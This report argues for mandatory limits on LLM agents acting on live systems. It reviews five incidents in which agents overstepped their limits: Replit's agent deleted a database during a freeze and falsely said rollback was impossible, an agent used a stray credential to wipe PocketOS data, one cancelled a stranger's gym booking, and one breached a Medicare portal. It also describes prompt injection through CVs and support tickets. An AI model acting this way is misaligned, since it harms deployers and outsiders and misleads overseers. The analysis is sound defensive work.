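# Mandatory safety practices for connecting large language models to production systems: which actions should be off limits and who should set them

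## How language models act on live systems, and what the proposed rules would cover

A large language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. On its own it can only write. Companies and governments make it act by connecting it to other software, so that its output can start a database query, send an email or refund a customer. A model connected in this way is called an agent, and it can take many actions in a row without a person approving each one. Some agents work on production systems, the live systems that customers, staff or the public depend on, rather than on test copies. A wrong command in a production system can destroy the only record of what a customer ordered, while a wrong command in a test copy takes an engineer an afternoon to fix.

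Security specialists have written a good deal of advice about connecting language models to live systems, most of it optional. The proposed rules would make parts of that advice mandatory. Following one request from start to finish makes it clearer what such rules could cover.

### One refund, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a customer tells an online shop's support desk that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that connects a model to its own systems. Its agent can read the order database and issue refunds.

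Before a customer writes, the shop's engineers give the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, includes "Issue refunds for a lost order" among its examples. The simplest way to limit the model is to leave a tool off the list, because the model can't call a tool that nobody has connected. But engineers can easily connect a tool that does more than they need. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks kept by a non-profit security community, describes a developer who wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them. A tool that runs any command the model writes is even less restrictive, because it can do the job of almost every tool the engineers left out.

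When the customer's message arrives, the shop's software sends the model one long text containing the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions and the message. Engineers can restrict what enters that text or mark the customer's words as coming from outside.

The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for other software to carry out an action. Here the call contains the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." No money moves until the deployer's code reads the request and carries it out. The shop can install a policy gate between the request and its execution. This is ordinary software that allows, refuses or holds each call by fixed rules. For example, it might allow refunds under 50 euros and hold larger ones for a member of staff.

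Engineers can also reduce the number of values the model supplies in a request. OpenAI advises them not to have the model fill in any value their software already has. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, the refund tool should take no inputs from the model, and the code should supply the order number. The model then cannot refund the wrong order by confusing two of them.

To carry out the call, the shop's code logs in to the database with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. The database checks only what the credential permits, so it treats a model's query the same as one from a clerk or a script, whatever the reason for it. The credential therefore limits the damage a query can do. OWASP describes a tool meant only to read data that logs in with an identity that can also insert, update and delete. If that identity is replaced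 with a read-only one, every attempt to write fails, whatever the model has asked for. The refund agent does need to write data, so its credential might cover only the refunds table.

Once the system carries out the model's request, the record changes and the payment goes out. Some limits can still reduce the damage at this stage. A cap on refunds per hour, for example, will not prevent a bad refund, but it gives staff time to notice the problem before many more go out.

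Finally, the shop's code sends the result back to the model as text, and the model either answers the customer or requests another tool call. The loop continues as long as the model keeps requesting tools, unless the deployer caps the number of rounds. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. Those calls have usually finished before the deployer's software sees them, so the deployer's code cannot block them. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool use goes through tools that deployers wrote and run themselves, so deployers control most of the points where a limit could be placed.

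### Why an agent differs from a script

Shops automated refunds long before language models, using scripts that take the same steps in the same order. An auditor can read such a script and see everything it could do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and declares the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can check the code against the declaration. An agent has no fixed program to check. Its task is given in ordinary language and can change from one sentence to the next, so nobody can specify the right privileges before hearing the task. The paper's example is an agent that works in a web browser. A user tells it to comment on one numbered issue in a software project's tracker, so it needs write access to one comment box. The user then asks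 for a summary of the same issue, which requires only read access.

People drafting rules can limit what an agent may ever do, but they can hardly list the exact permissions it will need for tasks users haven't thought of yet.

The same request can also produce different actions on different days. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard which correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests leaves the remaining 1 per cent for someone to exploit. A sentence in the shop's instructions such as "never delete customer records" therefore only makes deletion less likely, while a credential without permission to delete prevents it as long as the database enforces that restriction.

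A deeper difference is that a language model receives its instructions and its data as a single text and predicts the next fragment from all of it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025). Database programmers learned to keep commands apart from the data that strangers type into a web form, so that the database never executes a stranger's words. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling a language model to approve the application, the model may do so. Engineers can't have the model ignore every instruction it comes across, because agents need some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent learns to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, which is itself text from outside.

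An agent may also reach its goal in a way nobody foresaw. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. A script would disable updates only if a programmer had written that step.

### Error and manipulation

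Harm from an agent has two sources, the model's own errors and manipulation by outsiders. The model may invent an order number, misread a vague request, or take a shortcut like the one with the updates. Outsiders can manipulate it through prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, by planting text in material the model reads that makes it follow their instructions.

Supabase, a company that hosts databases and supplies tools for connecting models to them, describes in its documentation how a support ticket could lead a model to leak data. A customer files a ticket containing instructions for the model to copy a sensitive table into the reply. When an employee with broad permissions asks an agent simply to open the ticket, the agent may use those permissions to query the table and post the result where the customer can read it. Supabase's tools add text around query results to discourage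 models from following instructions in them, but the company acknowledges that this is not foolproof.

Errors and attacks require different kinds of evidence. A deployer can estimate an error rate by testing the agent on ordinary cases, and a better model should lower it. An attacker looks for the one phrasing that works, so a good average score on those tests is little evidence that the agent can resist attacks. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to picture the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. In the invented shop, an agent reading a customer's ticket would have only that customer's privileges.

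For drafting rules, the overlap between the two sources is more useful than the difference. OWASP defines excessive agency as the weakness that allows damaging actions regardless of why the model malfunctioned. A read-only credential keeps both a confused model and a manipulated one from changing data. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first and excessive agency third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and incident records agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in that reading, though this was also the first edition in which OWASP weighed the ranking against a large body of real incidents.

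### Two principles from 1975

In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for systems that many people share. The proposed limits draw mainly on two of them.

Least privilege means that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. A valet key, for example, starts the car but doesn't unlock the glovebox. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the principle mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

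They called the other principle separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use this for safe-deposit boxes. R. Needham saw in 1973 that the idea applied to computers, according to the original journal page, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course. Separation of duties applies the idea to jobs and roles by dividing a sensitive action so that no single person or program can complete it. For example, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it.

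Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and thought a design that broke one deserved a careful review. Making the principles compulsory for agents would go further than they did.

### Who is involved

The model developer trains the model, defines the format of tool calls and runs a few tools itself. The platform provider supplies the database or payment service, and often ready-made tools and credentials. The deployer picks the tools, holds the credentials and writes the code that connects the model to the tools. Outsiders, such as customers whose addresses are in the database or a merchant who never gets paid, bear losses without having chosen the model, the tools or the settings. They may not know that an agent is involved.

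The first three each control some of the safeguards. Supabase offers a read-only mode, but the deployer has to switch it on, and the tool that runs database queries is available by default. Supabase has not yet built narrower permissions for one login method, so a deployer who uses it must grant write access in every available permission category and cannot follow least privilege.

Supabase also tells its users never to connect these tools to production. Yet its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* acknowledges that people who build software mainly by prompting a model tend not to keep a separate test copy, and work directly on the live database. This is the company's impression of its users rather than a count, but it is more credible because Supabase has good reason to hope that people follow its advice.

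### The proposal and its two disputes

The proposed rules have three parts. Limits on tool access would restrict which tools an agent can call and with what inputs, and would prohibit some actions even if a person approves them at the time. Divided privileges would give each agent its own narrow credential and prevent any one agent or person from completing a sensitive action alone. Human approval would require a person to approve each high-consequence action before it takes effect. An action is high-consequence if a mistake would be damaging, hard to reverse or harmful to outsiders.

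The three parts come from several sources: the 1975 principles, the agencies' joint guidance, developers' and platforms' manuals, and OWASP. OWASP (2025) added a separate list of risks for agents and a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. OWASP's account of excessive agency is the closest to a common framework. It attributes the problem to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. These causes match the three parts fairly well, but dividing an action between two holders goes further than OWASP's remedy for excess permissions, which is a narrower credential.

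One dispute is over who should write the rules. Developers know the models, platforms build the permissions, and deployers know which actions would ruin them, but none of these groups represents outsiders who could be affected.

The other question is whether the rules should bind anyone. Much of the current advice is not binding, even on paper. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, requires the software that supplies the tools to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. But it states only that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a call, which in technical standards means a recommendation. Model Context Protocol (2024) already contained the same sentence. Even a "MUST" in this kind of standard binds only those who choose to follow it.

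People who favour mandates can point to the outsiders, who cannot protect themselves by choosing a more careful deployer if they never learn that an agent is at work. People who favour voluntary practice can point to the browser agent, because if the right privileges change with the task, a regulator who fixes them in advance will often get them wrong. Both sides can also cite the history of database attacks. According to David C, attacks that smuggled commands into web forms emerged in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites because of better defaults and methods. If he is right, better tools solved the problem, which supports voluntary practice. But the solution took a decade of breaches to arrive, and it depended on separating commands from data, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably inside a language model.

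## What went wrong when agents were given live access

Between July 2025 and September 2026, five incidents became public in which an agent damaged or broke into a live system. In three, the agent damaged systems that its own deployer relied on, and in the other two it acted on someone else's system. The cases differ in whether the limit on the agent was only an instruction in the text the model reads or a restriction that other software enforced.

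### Replit: a database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a platform where people make software by describing what they want to an agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code after eleven warnings in capital letters. Nine days into the project, after some database queries came back empty, it deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

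The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. The agent could reach live data because Replit then used a single database for testing and for real customers, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand, as Fortune reported. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, but SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation. A deployer needs recovery instructions that don't come from the agent.

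Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for testing and live use. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads its data from a read-only copy. If the agent removes a table from the test database, publishing the app can still remove it from the live one, but Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. Had this separation been in place in July 2025, the agent would have emptied a test database. It would still have ignored the freeze, and SaaStr doubts that Replit's new planning-only mode enforces one.

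### Amazon: thirteen hours without a cost tool

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, used the company's own coding agent, Kiro, to change a live service. The Financial Times later reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the resulting outage lasted 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) covers both that report and Amazon's reply.

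The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon said the interruption was brief, affected one of 39 geographic regions and prompted no customer enquiries. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objected that "one of 39" understates the outage because the tool went down for all of AWS's mainland China partition. Even by Quinn's account, the damage was modest. Amazon says no storage or database service failed, and nobody has reported lost data.

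Unlike Replit's agent, Kiro had safeguards beyond instructions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes that setting. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push a change. But Kiro had the permissions of the engineer who ran it, which were broader than expected. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

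Giving the agent a separate role, without permission to delete a live environment, would have prevented the deletion even if nobody was supervising the agent. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for routine work in a test copy of the system. The agent hit a credential that didn't match. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it then found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and the backups Crane was relying on. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's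 software didn't ask for confirmation.

PocketOS and Cursor each had written safety rules for the agent. The rule the agent later quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. It doesn't mention cloud storage, and no software enforced it. A human colleague would probably have seen that the same caution applied to cloud storage, but anyone who drafts a rule by listing commands will leave some out.

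The credential determined what the agent could do. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses, without knowing that it gave control of the whole Railway account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow such a token. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens restricted to a single workspace, project or environment, and concedes that the set-up process made it easy to pick the broadest token.

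Those narrower tokens may not have helped, though. They restrict where the holder can act, but Abdelwahab does not say that they restrict what the holder can do there. A token for managing the live site's web addresses needs access to the live project, so it might also be able to delete that project's storage. A token that allowed only changes to web addresses would have stopped the agent.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

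Reports differ on the dates and on the recovery. Crane's account and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* put the deletion on Friday 24 April. The OECD filed its incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, under 27 April. Both the OECD entry and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* mention a 30-hour outage, which looks like a misreading of Crane's complaint that 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS's customers were working again, with gaps in their records.

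Crane's first post said three months of reservations were gone, and the OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, still records "significant data loss". But Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a 27 April message from Crane confirming that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the restoration as apparently complete. The later accounts are better evidence because Crane wrote the first post before anyone knew the outcome.

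Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made by hand in its dashboard, but not deletions that software requested directly. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48 hours now apply to both. This change would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have let Crane reverse it that afternoon.

### The gym: a stranger removed from a waiting list

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a man named Andrew who had asked an agent to book a gym class. The events apparently date from April. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives a detailed account. Andrew was using OpenClaw, open-source software that turns a model into an agent. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It answered that it had already cancelled the first person's place as a test, so he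 was now third.

Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The gym's booking system checked who was making the request before adding anyone to a list, but not before removing someone. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back, and nobody appears to have told them.

Andrew's agent had no reported limit of its own, so the only enforced limits were those of the booking system, which did not check ownership before every cancellation. If it had, the agent's request would have failed. Requiring the agent to get Andrew's approval before changing anyone else's booking might also have worked, if software held the request until he answered.

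Australia's cyber agency, ASD (2026), advised individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions. The advice on tasks would have done little to protect the stranger, because booking a gym class is a low-risk task and the danger came from what the agent could access. Graham Barlow, a technology journalist, now ends every prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user. That is sensible, but an agent can ignore an instruction, as Lemkin's agent ignored his eleven warnings.

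The security researcher Florian Roth put more of the blame on Andrew, who had asked for something no legitimate feature offered. But the ABC reported that the agent cancelled the stranger's place before Andrew asked to move up.

Of the five cases, this one has the weakest evidence. It rests on the agent's messages and the account of Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products and has since deleted a blog post about the episode. The booking company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) notes that some stories of this kind feel like marketing, since an agent that goes too far at least appears powerful.

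### Medicare: an agent that nobody had let in

OpenAI's research team asked an internal agent to look into public spending on medicine. Before dawn on 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a weakness in the portal and got in without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

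The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive, while Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, say the portal held private information. Both sources agree that no individual's medical records were accessed.

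Narrower credentials would not have helped in this case, because the agent didn't use any. The limit had to be on its internet access. OpenAI could have restricted the agent to an approved list of sites, or added a policy gate that let it fetch published pages and refused all other requests. No published account describes such a limit. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could also have fixed the weakness earlier.

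Nothing was deleted, so there was nothing to restore. The later failure was in detecting the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after reviewing what it described as billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Australia's government says the case will inform its planned AI legislation. Ax Sharma of the firm Manifold Security told Coker that if a laboratory with OpenAI's resources can't see its own agent probing an outside system, other organisations should assume they can't either, unless they monitor their agents in real time.

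### Was it user error?

Amazon denied that AI had caused its outage. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. If Amazon is right, special rules for agents may address the wrong problem, and the ordinary access control that companies have practised for decades would be enough.

The other cases support much of this. At Replit and PocketOS, as at Amazon, the agent used access that somebody had left unrestricted, and restricting it would have prevented the damage without changing the model.

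A Railway customer reported the same kind of accident without mentioning an agent. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the customer tried to fix a fault by deleting one of two storage volumes through the same interface, and deleted the wrong one. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked on Railway's support forum whether the production data could be saved. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

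But that customer had set out to delete a volume. At PocketOS nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent went outside its task to find the credential. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing, and no one asked OpenAI's agent to break into a portal. If the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro also arrived at the deletion by itself, and Amazon's statement does not address that point. Abdelwahab, whose company had every reason to blame the agent, makes the fair point that a person who types a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that interpretation can drift. An excessive permission that staff have ignored for years may therefore become dangerous once an agent starts work.

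These incidents are harder to blame on user error than on misconfigured access. PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file the agent could read and had no recent backup of its own elsewhere. Computing reported that some people on X also blamed the company for trusting an agent with critical work. But Lemkin had no way to enforce a freeze, and Railway admits that its own set-up process steered people towards the broadest token. In the Medicare case, the gap was in a government server and was not caused by any of the user's settings.

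Both sides of the Amazon dispute have interests that could bias their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro and has set a goal for 80 per cent of its staff to use it each week. The Financial Times relied on unnamed Amazon employees, and Quinn says the company has laid off thousands. Quinn also observes that Amazon does not normally publish rebuttals about routine outages.

In another statement, published in March 2026, Amazon acknowledged that in one recent incident on its retail site an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again classed the cause as unrelated to AI, and said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Having an engineer between the AI tool and the live system was not enough to catch the mistake.

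Amazon's diagnosis supports enforced limits on access, though it may first appear to be an objection to them. If any tool or tired engineer could have caused the outage, the restriction belongs on the role, where it will stop all of them. The diagnosis leaves open whether a regulator should require such limits.

### What five incidents cannot show

Nobody can tell from these five cases how often agents cause such damage. That would require a count of failures and a count of either all agents with live access or all the actions they take, and none of the cases comes with those figures. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the Replit deletion, but a database of reported incidents leaves out the agents that worked without trouble. Laboratory tests do produce rates, and The Next Web mentions 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs at Britain's AI Security Institute, but a rate from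 chosen test scenarios does not carry over to ordinary use.

The sample also includes only cases that became public. Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses, Amazon employees talked to a newspaper, and Andrew's story reached the ABC. Of the two Railway deletions, the one involving an agent made news around the world, while the other got a single reply on a support forum. Companies that lose data quietly and have no founder with a social media following won't appear. The cases are therefore no basis for judging whether agents make more mistakes than people do.

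The five cases also do not cover the full range of failures. Three involve coding tools, none involves an agent that makes payments, and none involves prompt injection, which OWASP ranks as the leading risk. A thief who manipulates an agent has no reason to publicise it, and the victim may not know it happened.

The agents' own explanations reveal little about what went wrong. Replit's agent and Cursor both produced apologies that the press quoted widely, but Live Science cautions that a model generates such text from patterns, without truly understanding what it has done. Replit's agent also wrongly stated that the data could not be recovered. Investigators therefore need logs of what each agent did.

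A few cases are enough to show that an instruction to a model may fail, however emphatic it is, as Lemkin's warnings and PocketOS's written rules did. The table lists the five incidents alongside the safeguards that were missing.

| Incident | Access limited to the task | Enforced approval before the action | Way to undo the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Missing: one database for testing and live use | Missing: the freeze was only an instruction | Present, though the agent denied it |
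| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Missing: the engineer's role was too broad | Normally required, but ineffective with that role | Not reported; outage of about 13 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Missing: the token covered the whole account | Missing: no confirmation for deletions requested by software | Missing for the customer; the provider recovered the data |
| Gym booking, reported August 2026 | Missing: no ownership check on cancellations | Missing | Missing |
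| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Missing: no reported limit on outside sites, and a weakness in the portal | None reported | Nothing deleted; OpenAI took almost two months to document the breach |

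## Sorting actions by consequence and deciding which are off limits

In several of these incidents the agent's access was wider than its deployer had realised, so a deployer has to find out what its agent can do before deciding what to allow. In joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to grade each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They leave the scale and the cut-off points to each organisation.

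The agencies settle some cases themselves. They want deployers to prevent agents from changing their own privileges and to quarantine requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them. They also want a person to approve system resets, connections to outside networks and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

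The agencies seem to intend the approval rules as a backstop, because they also want safeguards against an agent moving from low-risk work into riskier work by itself. The rules may look redundant for an agent that does only low-risk work, since it would have no reason to ask to delete critical records.

### From a credential to three classes

The deployer starts by listing every action the agent's credentials permit, including those nobody intends it to take. The agencies describe a company that lets an agent write to any file on its devices so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. A list of everything the credentials permit would have included deleting any file as well as the intended action, installing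 patches, and someone reading it might have thought of the logs.

Tool labels can mislead whoever writes the list. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, graded 536 tools that agents can use. One AI-generated suggestion in their review rated a browser's search tool as having no effect, and missed an option that saves the output to a file. Their grades also disagreed with the hints that toolmakers attach to tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Their grades are drafts, so the hints are not always wrong when the two disagree, but a deployer shouldn't copy the hints without checking them.

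The next step is to grade each action. Impact covers the money at stake, the number of people affected and whether they are outsiders. Tests on ordinary cases give an estimate of how likely an error is. For reversibility, Waghmare and Sufi offer a scale of five levels:

- no effect: the agent may act alone;
- restorable: the agent may act alone but must tell someone afterwards;
- compensable, meaning that someone can make up for the action at a known, limited cost: the agent asks first or draws on a pre-approved budget;
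- hard to recover, meaning that repair takes a person or an open-ended effort: the agent asks every time;
- irreversible: the agent never acts alone, though a person may authorise the action.

*POLAR* (2026) scores actions numerically instead. An action with an exact inverse scores 1, an action that someone can compensate for scores lower in proportion to the loss, and an action with an irreversible or outside effect scores 0. For example, if a supplier charges a 20 per cent fee to take back a mistaken order, the order might score 0.8.

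Likelihood should carry the least weight of the three. Suppose tests suggest that an agent will delete the wrong data once in 100,000 attempts, at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss is only $50 per attempt, but a single $5 million loss could put a company out of business despite the savings on the other attempts. The estimate also covers accidents but not attacks.

The deployer then places each action in one of three classes. An action is free, meaning that the agent may take it alone, if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. A high-consequence action needs human approval. The best reason to put an action in the third class, off limits, is that it would disable the safeguards on which the other two classes depend. Irreversibility alone is not enough, since a person can authorise even an irreversible action. For example, a manager who wrongly approves the deletion of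 an order loses the company that order, but one who wrongly approves the deletion of the backups also removes its protection against every later mistake.

### A retailer's ten tools

Imagine a retailer whose operations agent has ten tools. The table shows one reasonable way to sort them.

| Tool | What a mistake could do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up an order | Put a customer's details where a later action could leak them | Free |
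| 2. Check stock | Very little | Free |
| 3. Add a note to an order | Confuse staff, who can restore the old text | Free |
| 4. Email a customer | Disclose something nobody can take back | Free for fixed templates sent to the address on the order; otherwise approval |
| 5. Issue a refund | Lose money that the customer may not return | Free up to $50, within a total limit; otherwise approval |
| 6. Change a price | Sell goods at a loss | Approval |
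| 7. Order goods from a supplier | Commit money to unwanted stock | Approval |
| 8. Restart a server | Take the shop offline | Approval |
| 9. Delete stored data | Destroy customer records, logs or backups | Approval for customer and order records; off limits for logs and backups |
| 10. Change access permissions | Remove the other limits | Off limits |

Tool 9 falls into two classes because the consequence depends on what the agent deletes. The retailer therefore has to classify the whole request, including its inputs, not just the tool.

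Email shows why reversibility alone can't decide an action's class. Waghmare and Sufi put any message to an outsider in their top level, because deleting the stored copy does not make the reader forget it. If the retailer followed that strictly, a person would have to approve every delivery notice. But they also say that considering reversibility does not replace judging severity, and a delivery notice does little harm even though nobody can recall it. The risk lies in free text and unfamiliar addresses, so the retailer requires approval for those.

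### Candidates for an outright ban

An agent that can change its own access can bypass the whole classification, because its new credential may permit actions that nobody has graded. The six agencies call for prohibiting agents from changing their own access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead calls for explicit authorisation of any increase in access. Letting the agent request access but never grant it would nearly satisfy both positions. A member of staff can then use their own credential to give the agent extra access for an hour, for example, while the agent's credential never includes the power to grant access.

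Agents should also be barred from deleting audit records. Investigators need these records because an agent's own account may be false, as it was at Replit. The agencies would let a person approve a deletion after reviewing the request, but they also recommend isolating agents where they cannot write to logs at all, which amounts to a ban. A ban is better because a reviewer would have to read the logs to know whether deleting them was innocent, which is a lot of work for a routine request. Companies do need to clear out old logs, but a scheduled script can do that once the logs reach a fixed age.

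The agencies' list does not single out backups, but its closest item is the deletion of critical records, which the agencies would allow with human approval. Waghmare and Sufi would also let a person authorise unrecoverable destruction. The argument for banning models from deleting backups at all is that backups determine how much can be recovered after any other deletion. At PocketOS, one command removed both the live database and the backups its founder was counting on. As with logs, a scheduled script can delete old backups instead of the model.

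Safety systems, such as alarms and emergency stops, protect people from harm that restoring a backup cannot undo. The most relevant advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber agency CISA issued with partners including the German and Dutch agencies. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as that in a power station. The guidance concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, according to the news article *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*. Safety decisions include when an alarm should sound, as well as whether to switch it off.

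The wording leaves some room for exceptions. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler of the security firm Darktrace Federal described the guidance as encouraging caution. Technicians sometimes have to switch off an alarm for maintenance, but they can do it themselves. The retailer's ten tools include no safety system, but the retailer should check that tool 8 can't restart the computer that runs the warehouse's fire alarms.

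These bans can prolong outages. If logs fill a disk at three in the morning and the shop goes down, an agent with permission to delete them could restore service in seconds. Under the ban, the agent has to wake an engineer. The retailer can make such outages rarer by clearing logs on schedule, but it can't rule them out.

### Small actions that add up

The retailer's $50 threshold does not cap its total losses. If a customer talks the agent into refunds, or the agent misreads the returns policy, it could issue 200 refunds of $50, a total of $10,000, without any staff seeing them. The retailer therefore also needs a cumulative limit. A limit of $1,000 a day would stop the agent after 20 such refunds. A thief could still take $1,000 every day, or $30,000 in 30 days, so the retailer might add a monthly limit of $5,000 and a lower one for each customer.

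Once the agent reaches a limit, it has to stop and refer the case to a person. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that help run computer networks, also recommends budgets for tool calls, time and risk, partly to keep an agent from trying one tool after another during an emergency.

Limits on each agent may not cap a company's total risk when it runs many agents. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents at a company prepared to put $250,000 at risk in a day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and a price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its daily limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. The company stayed within the limit with ten agents but reached 48 times the limit with a thousand.

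Mohammadi's remedy is a shared account that the agents cannot alter. Before each order goes out, software charges the account with a cautious estimate of what the company could not recover, which in the simulation was 52 per cent of the price. A $50,000 order therefore uses $26,000 of the budget. Nine such orders use $234,000, and the software refuses the tenth. The shared account kept every run within the limit. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the separate limits let the full sum through, while the shared account let through $459,000 however finely the attacker divided it.

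Halting the agents once losses reached the limit worked less well. When loss reports arrived late, the company's losses grew to 2.2 times the limit because the orders had already gone out.

With its budget set equal to the company's limit, the shared account accepted all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14 per cent of those the alert set off, and some of those it rejected may have been good purchases. The result comes from a simulation with invented figures, and it depends on charging the right amount to the account. If someone labels a final sale as refundable, the account will understate the risk. For refunds, the retailer can avoid this problem by counting the full amount, assuming that no customer will pay it back.

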